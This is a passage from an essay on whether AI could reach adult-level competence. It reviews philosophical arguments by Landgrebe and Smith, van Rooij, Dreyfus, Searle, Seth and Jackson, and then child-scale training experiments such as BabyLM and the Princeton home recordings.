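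A machine learning model's low error on past data is a guide to its future performance only if the future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps shifting and no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

They also answer two theoretical objections. Mathematicians have proved that a neural network with a single hidden layer, which computes

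g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region, if the layer is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this proves only that suitable numbers A, b and C exist. It doesn't show that training will find them, and it assumes a fixed function to approximate, which a shifting world may not offer.

The other objection comes from the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith do not think the mind is non-physical, but they point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. A simulation would also need the equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which no one can measure. Even a perfect simulation would produce only one of the many courses a life could take.

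These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever predict a whole human life in detail, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a machine could do an adult's job. *Your Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies the argument's unstated assumption that building a general intelligence requires emulating the kind of system that produces human intelligence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the book is about perfect modelling and shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematics.

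Competence may require only a good approximation. The atmosphere is also a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, but their forecast for tomorrow is good enough to plan a picnic. Even in Peters's bet, a player who knows the odds can make her wealth grow by staking only a quarter of it each round. Her long-run factor is then √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006, a gain of about 0.6 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith warn against generalising from so simple a case, and people seldom know the odds in real life. But the bet does show that someone can do well in a non-ergodic process.

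Their account of people makes the difficulty worse. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. By their own argument, the brain has no adequate mathematical model of its surroundings, because no such model exists. So responding well can't require one. They could answer that brains don't work by running models, but then their case depends on a difference between brains and computers that non-ergodicity does not establish.

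Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail if testers keep renewing their tests with material that no model has seen. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 fits poorly with that prediction, even if practice on similar games explains part of that success.

They have better grounds for distrusting published scores. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowered scores, but models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which raised them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test does not show that a model lacks the ability.

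### Learning from examples of behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument nearly everything that Landgrebe and Smith deny, including that thinking is computation and that some program of manageable size behaves like a person. They argue that no one could find such a program by training on examples in a realistic amount of time.

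They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples of human behaviour from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

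Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all available behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 2 of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time, and Ingenia only has to do slightly better than that, with a probability that isn't negligible.

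Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that the task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. Like most results of this kind, it assumes that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution, which nearly all specialists believe but nobody has proved.

The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance. The puzzle is to say which is true. Work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the labelled strings several times, test the resulting programs on fresh strings, and see whether the best of them did better than chance.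 That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is impressive in loose tests but wrong in a vast number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof at the step where the labelled strings go into Ingenia's method. The method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the strings can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look like the output of a secret code. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail to learn those distributions. The proof therefore shows only that some distributions are impossible to learn quickly, which computer scientists have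 known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label these photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

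Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. A learner with suitable built-in assumptions can exploit this structure, as neural networks designed for images do when they process photographs. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no built-in assumptions make it learnable.

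One could try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms whose output is unpredictable. For example, no one could learn to predict the messages that a spy encrypts with a secret list of random numbers. But Guerzhoy considers this an unnatural learning problem, and no educated adult could predict those messages either.

He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a more general argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce users of human-level language in a reasonable time, then their appearance on earth was either an almost unbelievable accident or a sign that the supposedly hard problems are easy. This argument has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not produce people by learning from examples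 of human behaviour.

Even if the proof were repaired, the theorem would be hard to apply, because it describes how the difficulty grows as situations get longer but doesn't give the length at which the task becomes hopeless. A blind guess at the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is right once in 100,000 times, whereas a large model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15 per cent, according to the scaling formula. That figure is consistent with a theorem about unlimited growth, but the theorem doesn't show that the situations adults meet are too long to model.

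Of the four claims, this one would be the biggest obstacle to a machine reaching adult level, because it covers both predicting people and taking over their work by imitating them. But a machine can do a job well without doing what a person would do. The device that salts soup by measuring the broth did not learn from a cook, and a program can learn to write code from the results of running it.

### Skill without rules

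The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers were trying to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that this approach was based on a false view of skill. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that people mostly cope with a situation without mentally representing it. They see at once what matters in it because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among people with shared ways of doing things.

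*Mind over Machine* (1986), which Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, illustrates this with learner drivers. A beginner changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. This goes wrong on a steep hill or with a heavy load, so the instructor adds exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. An expert changes gear when the engine sounds and feels right. If the expert's skill were a set of rules, the expert would also need rules for deciding which of them applied, and further rules for applying those. Dreyfus concluded that at some point a person must simply see what the situation calls for, and that no list of instructions could replace this.

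The argument has held up well as a criticism of the AI of its day. But a neural network learns from examples, not from written rules about gears or soup, and what it learns is often as hard to put into words as what the driver knows. Its skill needn't consist of rules about the task just because the computer follows exact rules of arithmetic. Nerve cells also obey the laws of physics, and Dreyfus never concluded from this that people drive by applying those laws.

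Dreyfus anticipated this reply in the introduction to the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He argued that any set of examples fits countless patterns, and that a network may learn one that no person would. He told the story, which may be a legend, of a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a different day from those without, and the network had learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy. Dreyfus thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a similar body.

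What remains of his argument is now an empirical question. Language models have no bodies, but they learn many human ways of grouping things from text written by people who do. They still make the sort of mistakes he predicted, such as Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI, where the model apparently missed what mattered in the examples it had.

Landgrebe and Smith make a similar but stronger claim. They write that much of human behaviour rests on a practical intelligence below the level of consciousness, and that there could never be suitable data for a machine to learn it from. That seems too strong. People rarely describe how they unscrew a bottle cap, but cameras can record them doing it, and a robot can practise. Fable 5.2 has already used a robot to unscrew a bottle cap.

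Dreyfus's original argument, if sound, means that a programmer cannot make a machine do an adult's job by writing down how adults do it. It does not rule out training a machine to adult level. The later argument could rule that out if some mental tasks turn out to depend on having a body, although the standard for adult level used here excludes motor skills themselves.

### Simulating a mind and having one

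In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and an English rule book. He cannot read Chinese. When someone passes in a question, he looks up its characters in the book, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that people outside believe they are corresponding with someone fluent. Searle argued that he would not understand any of the correspondence, and that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

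The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the book and the baskets, understands Chinese. In the same way, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in the speaker's brain does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics then say that his brain would be running a second mind, whose understanding he does not share. This last exchange has persuaded few people on either side.

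Searle grants at the start that the room's answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, which is the important point for adult-level AI. He denies that the program has the same inner states as a person, but he puts no limit on what it can do.

Searle also pointed out that nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a storm. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether a mind is more like a storm or a calculator. Skilled work is mostly like the calculator, because a contract drafted by a simulated lawyer is a real contract that the client can sign.

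The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed the most detailed recent case against conscious computers. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether it feels like something to be that system. He doubts computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness regardless of what carries them out, and proposes that consciousness depends on being alive.

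His main reason is that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware. For example, nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by spreading through cell membranes, so an electronic neuron would need detectors in an unworkable number of places. Some of the electrical pulses that neurons use to signal also seem to help maintain the cell by protecting it from harmful oxygen compounds.

Seth bases another argument on the energy that computers use. They use some of it to keep every 1 a 1, so that a program gives the same result on any machine and can outlast all of them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls a computation "mortal" if it cannot be separated from its hardware. Brains use so little energy that Seth thinks any computation in them must be mortal. If consciousness depends on mortal computation, copying a brain's program to silicon would not reproduce its consciousness.

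Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course and would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things, but he doesn't present his arguments as proof. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems, in which case they can't show that consciousness depends on life.

Functionalists answer with a thought experiment about replacing neurons, best known in the version the philosopher David Chalmers published in 1995. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until the whole brain is silicon. Because the chips respond identically, the person behaves and speaks exactly as before.

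If the silicon brain has no experience, it must have disappeared at some stage of the replacement. It could have vanished all at once, but it would be strange if a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. Or it could have faded gradually. Halfway through, the person would see a bright red shirt as faint pink, while sincerely insisting that it was bright red and reasoning as clearly as ever. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own experience without any fault in their thinking. He concludes that the experience most likely stays, and that anything with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain is conscious too.

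Seth reports two objections. The philosopher Ned Block says the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on the material, it would change during the operation, and people don't always notice changes in their experience. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that such chips could exist, since neurons affect each other through chemistry and metabolism as well as electrical signals. A chip that did not reproduce the chemistry and metabolism would behave differently from a neuron, so the argument would give no reason to think the experience would remain.

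Their objection is strong against anyone who expects to move a particular person's mind into today's computers. It is weaker in principle, because Chalmers could ask for chips that also reproduce the chemical effects, and nobody has shown where such additions would have to stop. Block's objection is harder to answer. The chips guarantee that the patient would report normal experience whether Chalmers or Block is right, so we can't use the reports to decide between them.

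That is also why the dispute has so little bearing on competence. If Searle and Seth are right, a computer can't have a person's inner states. But the machine in the thought experiment, conscious or not, passes every test the person would have passed. Seth's argument could imply a limit on performance only if some kinds of intelligence require consciousness, a possibility he leaves open. GPT-5 did mathematics at adult level, so unless it was conscious, consciousness isn't necessary for everything that people once associated with it. Whether judgement depends on feelings is a separate question, and so is whether a machine could have feelings.

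### What Mary learns

Some people who accept all this still think that a machine trained on records would lack a kind of knowledge. Their best argument comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. His *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in the eye and brain of someone looking at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

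Like a language model, Mary in her room has learned about colour from other people's descriptions, but she has a great advantage over any actual model because her books are complete. If she is still missing something, giving a model more text won't supply it.

David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988) he wrote that he had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, and so didn't know what it was like and couldn't find out from lessons. In his view, he lacked only certain abilities. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can remember, imagine and recognise the taste. Mary likewise gains the ability to picture red and to recognise it by sight. People can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading a book either, but no one concludes from this that there are non-physical facts about bicycles.

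Lewis's answer has its own difficulties. While Mary is looking at an exact shade of red, she seems to know what it is like, although she may be unable to tell it from a very similar shade a minute later. Other critics imagine a Mary who can't visualise anything but knows what red is like while she is looking at it. In both cases she seems to have the knowledge without the abilities. Jackson later gave up his conclusion and came to believe that the physical facts are all the facts there are, though many philosophers still defend the original argument.

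Neither answer gives much reason to think that a machine must fall short of adult competence. In 1982 Jackson held that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world, which is what "epiphenomenal" means in his title. If he was right, knowing what red is like could never change what Mary says or how she does in an exam. Lacking that knowledge would leave a gap in her inner life, but a machine with the same gap could do the same work.

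If Lewis was right, what experience teaches does affect performance, because a person who can recognise a taste can do things that others can't. But he also thought that experience was only the practical way to get these abilities, and that sufficiently precise brain surgery could in principle produce the same change in someone who had never had the experience. A developer can make a comparable change by adjusting a network's weights. To tell Vegemite from other yeast spreads, the machine would need a chemical sensor and some labelled samples, and its makers could check whether it had the ability by testing it on a jar it hadn't sampled before.

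## What machines learn from one child's share of data

Most of the arguments so far concern machines that nobody has built. But researchers have trained models on roughly what one child hears or sees, using text, video and sound, and compared what the models learned with what children can do. Some studies compare learning methods on the same data, while others apply one method to data from different children.

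A success in such an experiment would be more informative than a failure. If a network that started from random weights learned a skill from the data one child gets, that skill would require neither trillions of tokens nor a brain shaped by evolution. If the network failed, the cause could be its learning method, its lack of inborn structure, or what the recordings leave out.

### A hundred million words

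In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers try to build the best language model from no more words than a child might encounter. The main track allows 100 million words, about as many as a person has heard and read by the age of 13. A smaller track allows 10 million, which a child in a very talkative home hears in less than a year. Entrants can choose their own texts or use the organisers' collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the collection's 100-million-word version, which includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from the simple-English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation.

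The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their pooled answers score 96 per cent.

Models do well on BLiMP with surprisingly little text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives the best published scores as 81 per cent from 10 million words and 86 per cent from 100 million. Both come from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in blanks. In 2025 some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on vastly more text.

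Repetition probably helped, since entrants could go through their text as often as they liked until 2025, and Charpentier and colleagues had noticed that more passes gave better results. The limit is now ten passes. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a French entry, reports that the best English score on the leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75 per cent. The limit may explain part of the gap between that score and GPT-BERT's 86.

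The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "the boy who is smiling is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, even though the first is nearer. Models based on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design, scored barely above chance on forming questions, and increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. GPT-2 is also weaker than GPT-BERT on ordinary grammar, so a better design might form questions better too. Still, Bazin and colleagues point out that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

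The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, so inborn constraints must narrow the choice. Some researchers have said he is wrong because language models learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models have learned grammar convincingly only from far more text than a human could encounter. They also don't take the failures of small models as proof that Chomsky was right, because another kind of learner without inborn grammar might succeed.

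They also found that it makes little consistent difference whether a model learns from speech to children or from other text. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children got the same score on BLiMP as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Children may be getting information from their parents' speech that the models cannot use, such as who is talking to them.

### Facts are harder than grammar

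A model that has learned which sentences are grammatical may still have learned almost nothing about what they describe. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of September 2026. The entries scored 67 to 73 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test. They scored 36 to 41 per cent on a test of everyday physical knowledge, such as how to use household objects, where guessing would score 37.5 per cent.

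The models also had difficulty keeping track of changes. If someone moves a key from a drawer to a box, the model should predict that the key is in the box. The ten entries scored between 17 and 29 per cent on such questions. The 2025 version of this test offered five possible answers, so guessing would score 20 per cent.

The leading entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that planned and ran its own experiments. One of its methods was to hide more of the nearby words that would reveal an answer, so the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. This and related changes raised the average over nine measures from 42.02 to 42.25.

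Grammar is probably easier because every sentence provides practice in it. Ten million words contain more than a million sentences, nearly all with a subject and a verb. Few mention that a full cup spills when tipped over, which a child learns by tipping one. The poor results on physical knowledge are therefore weak evidence about what a child's whole experience could teach a machine, but they show that the words alone are not enough for current methods.

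Small models also lack one of the most useful abilities of large ones, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions and examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing entries this way, but concluded that models trained on so little text cannot do it reliably. They cite research showing that the circuits it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly ten to twenty times as much language as an adult has heard and read. For tests of reading comprehension and reasoning, the organisers therefore train every entry further, on up to 10,000 examples per task.

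This complicates the view that recorded experience can replace a childhood. Supporters of that view point to how quickly models can learn, but models seem to acquire this ability only after reading far more than a person does. There may be shortcuts, such as first training a model on Lee and colleagues' grid patterns, which don't add to the number of words it reads.

BabyLM has also tried giving models a teacher. In the 2025 interaction track, the winning model wrote endings to stories, and a larger Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Training then made endings with high scores more likely. The winner averaged 54.4 on language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT trained on plain text. According to the organisers' call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no interactive entry beat those in the main text track. The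 organisers have since merged the two tracks.

That result is weak evidence against the view that the years must be lived, because a score for a finished story is much poorer teaching than a parent's, and only four teams took part. But it does show that adding interaction does not always help. Another paper at the 2025 workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising breaches of the unspoken rules of conversation, such as saying what is true and relevant.

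### From one home to the next

BabyLM's collections mix material from thousands of people, whereas a child mostly hears one family. The BabyView project uses head-mounted cameras to record what individual children see and hear at home. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families with children between six months and three years old. The amounts ranged from about 1,000 to 726,000 tokens. The table gives results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, averaged over five training runs. Guessing scores 50 per cent on both tests.

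| Training data | Tokens | Grammar (%) | Knowledge of the world (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2 | 50.2 |
| Family with the most data | 726,000 | 58.1 | 50.1 |
| All 20 families together | 2,842,000 | 67.1 | 50.1 |

More data clearly improved the models' grammar but not their knowledge of the world. However, a model trained on 258,000 tokens from one family scored 59.5 per cent on grammar, while one trained on 570,000 tokens from another scored 56.0. Repeated runs on the same data differed by two or three points, so a single comparison like this is weak evidence. Across all the experiments, models also tended to do better when their data covered a wider range of meanings and sentence structures.

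Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of invented conversations between adults and children, written by GPT-4, and scores for knowledge improved as well. The researchers suggest that talk at home may contain too little about the wider world, and that books and outings supply the rest. But the invented conversations also draw on what GPT-4 learned from its own enormous corpus, so they are not really a child's share of data.

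In October, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, compared homes more fairly by training every model on exactly 100,000 words. They trained nine models for each of 16 children and tested them on new speech from all the homes. They measured performance in bits per word, which is the same average penalty as in pretraining but calculated per word with base-2 logarithms. On average, a model did 0.77 bits better on speech from its own child's home than on speech from the others, which means it gave the right word about 1.7 times the probability. The advantage appeared for all 16 children, and more than half of it remained 6 to 12 months later.

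Nearly all of this advantage came from vocabulary, so it is weak evidence that each child acquires a distinct understanding of the world. Words that had not occurred in a model's training data made up 6 per cent of the test but accounted for 95 per cent of the advantage. They include names, household expressions and mistakes in the transcripts. A much simpler program, which only counts how often each word follows the previous four, produced almost the same pattern of similarities between homes. The models for different children hardly differed in grammar.

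Mixing speech from several homes had a similar effect. Using data from 18 children instead of one, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, improved prediction of speech from all the homes by about 0.36 bits per word but did not clearly change performance on grammar. One family's conversation therefore seems about as good as another's for learning grammar, at least at this very small scale. A child in a talkative home hears 100,000 words in about three days.

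### Sight and words

A model trained only on text has no way to connect the word "ball" with a ball. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published the best-known attempt to make that connection from one child's experience, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period.

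The network turned each video frame and each transcribed utterance into a list of numbers. Training made these lists more alike for frames and utterances that occurred together, and less alike for mismatched pairs. The training data didn't label which object a word referred to. But if "ball" was often said while a ball was in view, the lists for the word and for frames showing a ball gradually became more alike.

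To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures from the boy's world. Across 22 words, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This disproved the idea that learning any word meanings from such a record requires built-in knowledge of language. The network's vocabulary was still far smaller than a two-year-old's, and the words were mostly names of visible things. The network also received the speech as written words, whereas a baby has to work out where one word stops and the next begins.

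Larger-scale attempts to learn from pictures have been disappointing. In BabyLM's picture track, half of the 100 million words came with images, of which there were 2.9 million. No entry beat the organisers' own models, and 2025 had only one entry. The organisers' models averaged about 55 on language tasks, below the best models trained on text alone. Charpentier and colleagues accept that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held entrants back. Captioned pictures are also a poor substitute for a child's view, because a caption describes its picture, while a father may be talking about lunch as his daughter looks at the cat.

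### A thousand days of speech

The most complete record of what individual children hear comes from the First 1,000 Days project at Princeton. Researchers installed cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) used the recordings from eight of these homes to train a separate model for each child. The recordings covered 495 to 990 days and yielded 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech around each child, or 6 to 27 million words.

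The model learned from sound, with no alphabet or dictionary. Its encoder sorted the sound into 512 kinds of unit, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and its decoder learned to predict which unit would come next. At first the training schedule held the decoder back so that the units could stabilize. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times in speech it had not trained on.

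The model received the speech in the order the family spoke it, one day at a time, starting from when the child was two months old. The daily amount rose from two hours to eight by the time the child was 14 months old. After each day's speech, the model also trained again on speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up than distant ones. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way sleeping brains seem to reactivate memories.

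The model for a child the researchers call Coral learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 basic sounds of English by about 15 months. The missing sound, the middle consonant in "measure", was too rare in the recordings. By 24 months, the model had learned thousands of words. The researchers compared its progress with monthly reports from Coral's parents on a standard list of 649 words. Coral understood 97 of these words at 12 months and an estimated 632 at 24 months, and the model learned nearly all of them at a similar rate. Across the eight children, the models reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the corresponding child on average.

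The model needed to go through each day's speech 25 to 30 times. With one pass it learned hardly any words, and five passes were still too few. For an eight-hour day, 25 passes amount to 200 hours of speech, so a toddler replaying it during twelve hours of sleep would have to do so about 16 times faster than real time. Animals do replay some memories at high speed, but nobody has shown that babies go over everything they hear two dozen times. Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, so with 25 passes the model processed 250 million words in one simulated year, more than most people hear and read in twenty years.

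The amount of speech also mattered. With 70 per cent of the daily recordings, Coral's model learned about nine tenths as many of the listed words as it did with all of them. With 30 per cent it learned only 80 words, and with 10 per cent it learned none. Raviv and colleagues conclude that such research needs very dense recordings. But 10 per cent is a little under an hour of speech a day, or somewhat less than 100,000 words a month, and some children hear about that much and still learn to talk. Either the settings chosen for the full recordings did not suit the smaller amounts, or children can learn from much less speech than this model can.

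The close match with each child is less impressive because the researchers fitted three of the model's settings to that child's own progress. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated its weights, and the age at which the child knew about half the list to set when the decoder began learning at full speed. They also chose the number of replays that gave the best match. With these settings, it is unsurprising that each model reached half the list at about the same age as its child. The settings determined the steepness of vocabulary growth less directly, and the models matched the children less well on that measure.

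The models and children tended to learn nouns in a similar order, which is a stronger sign of a real resemblance. But this may only be because both learn common words first. In *Baby Scale*, a model's predictions explained when children learned particular words no better than word frequency did.

To remove background noise from the recordings, software transcribed the speech and read the transcripts aloud in eight synthetic women's voices, one of them based on the mother's. This also removed echoes, interruptions and most of the melody of real speech. The model could not see, act or get an answer from anyone. It learned which sounds belong together in "cup" without connecting them to a cup, so it learned the forms of words but not their meanings.

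Starting from random weights, the same design learned the sounds of English and thousands of word forms in each of eight homes, using only what one child could have heard. These early steps in language evidently do not require inborn knowledge of particular sounds or words, although the researchers supplied the design, the timetable and the replay. Simulating 30 months took 42 hours on a single graphics processor, about 500 times faster than real time.

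### More computation from the same words

Replay works by doing more computation on the same data. Most models trained on a child's share of words use very little computation in total. The larger GPT-BERT that the BabyLM organisers trained in 2025 has about 120 million weights and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. At six operations per weight and token, that comes to

6 × 1.2 × 10⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

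If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it matches the computation used to train the model in twenty minutes. By the age of 13, when a person has encountered the same 100 million words, the brain has done some 350,000 times as much. Much of that computation went on other things, but matching the number of words still does not make the comparison fair.

BabyLM's rules limit words and passes over the data but not computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so entrants could try to narrow this gap by using more computation. However, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the text tracks. A large network that sees a small text many times begins to memorise its accidental details, and then gets worse at predicting new text.

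Penalising large weights discourages a network from memorising its training data. Feng and Frank tried eight training recipes on small amounts of speech and invented dialogue. The recipe with the strongest safeguards against memorising and 40 passes through the data, twice their usual number, did best in 14 of 20 comparisons, and their original recipe never came first.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford fixed the data at 200 million tokens, about what a person has heard and read by the age of 16 or 17, and allowed unlimited computation. They penalised large weights 30 times as strongly as usual, and bigger models kept improving where they would otherwise have started to memorise. Training several models independently and averaging their predictions helped more. They estimated that combining the two methods, with ever more and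 larger models, would match what their standard recipe could do with about five times as much data.

That is a real saving, and it came from changes most developers had little reason to try while text was plentiful. But a model reads at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person does, and the saving is tiny compared with that gap. The scaling formula allows a saving of up to about ninefold from using larger models, but the two savings can't simply be multiplied, because part of the first also comes from larger models.

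### Only the first few years

No one has tested whether the experience of a person's whole upbringing would be enough to train an adult-level AI. BabyLM's larger track has as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, but the words come from many people's speech and writing, and most of its tests concern sentences that a much younger child could handle. The longest of the Princeton recordings covers 990 days, less than a seventh of a twenty-year upbringing. It ends before the child goes to school, learns to read or makes a friend outside the family.

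Better equipment can't make a twenty-year record faster to collect. The Princeton team began recording in February 2022. If a family had kept its cameras running since then, its record of a twenty-year upbringing would be complete in 2042. A model could then process that record in about two weeks at the speed of the Princeton simulation.

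## Which kinds of experience understanding depends on

A complete twenty-year recording would contain much that a person can do without, since many people become competent adults without ever seeing, or without ever hearing. Others have grown up with sight and hearing but without a family, and some deaf people have grown up without a full language. Comparing these groups gives some idea of which parts of a childhood matter most. Researchers can make a similar comparison with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about the senses but have few or none themselves.

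### What people born blind know

John Locke believed that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind man who was told that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while thinking that "yellow" meant their texture. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, has tested this idea with people blind from birth.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave blind and sighted people the names of 30 animals to sort by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

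Colour is also the feature that sighted people describe most consistently. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, but they didn't. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, they grouped bats with mammals for texture and with birds for shape. People can infer feathers and wings from knowing that an animal is a bird, but no such rule would tell them that pigs and flamingos are both pink.

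*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes knowing facts about colours from understanding what colour is for. Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021) reports that half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The two groups also reasoned alike about objects from an imaginary island, whose colours they could not have learned from anyone. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that conversation conveys how colour works better than it conveys which things have which colour.

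Locke was therefore wrong about understanding. Blind people miss many particular facts, and presumably also lack the ability to picture red, which Lewis thought people could in practice gain only through experience. Neither lack prevents anyone from practising law or running a business.

### How much data blindness removes

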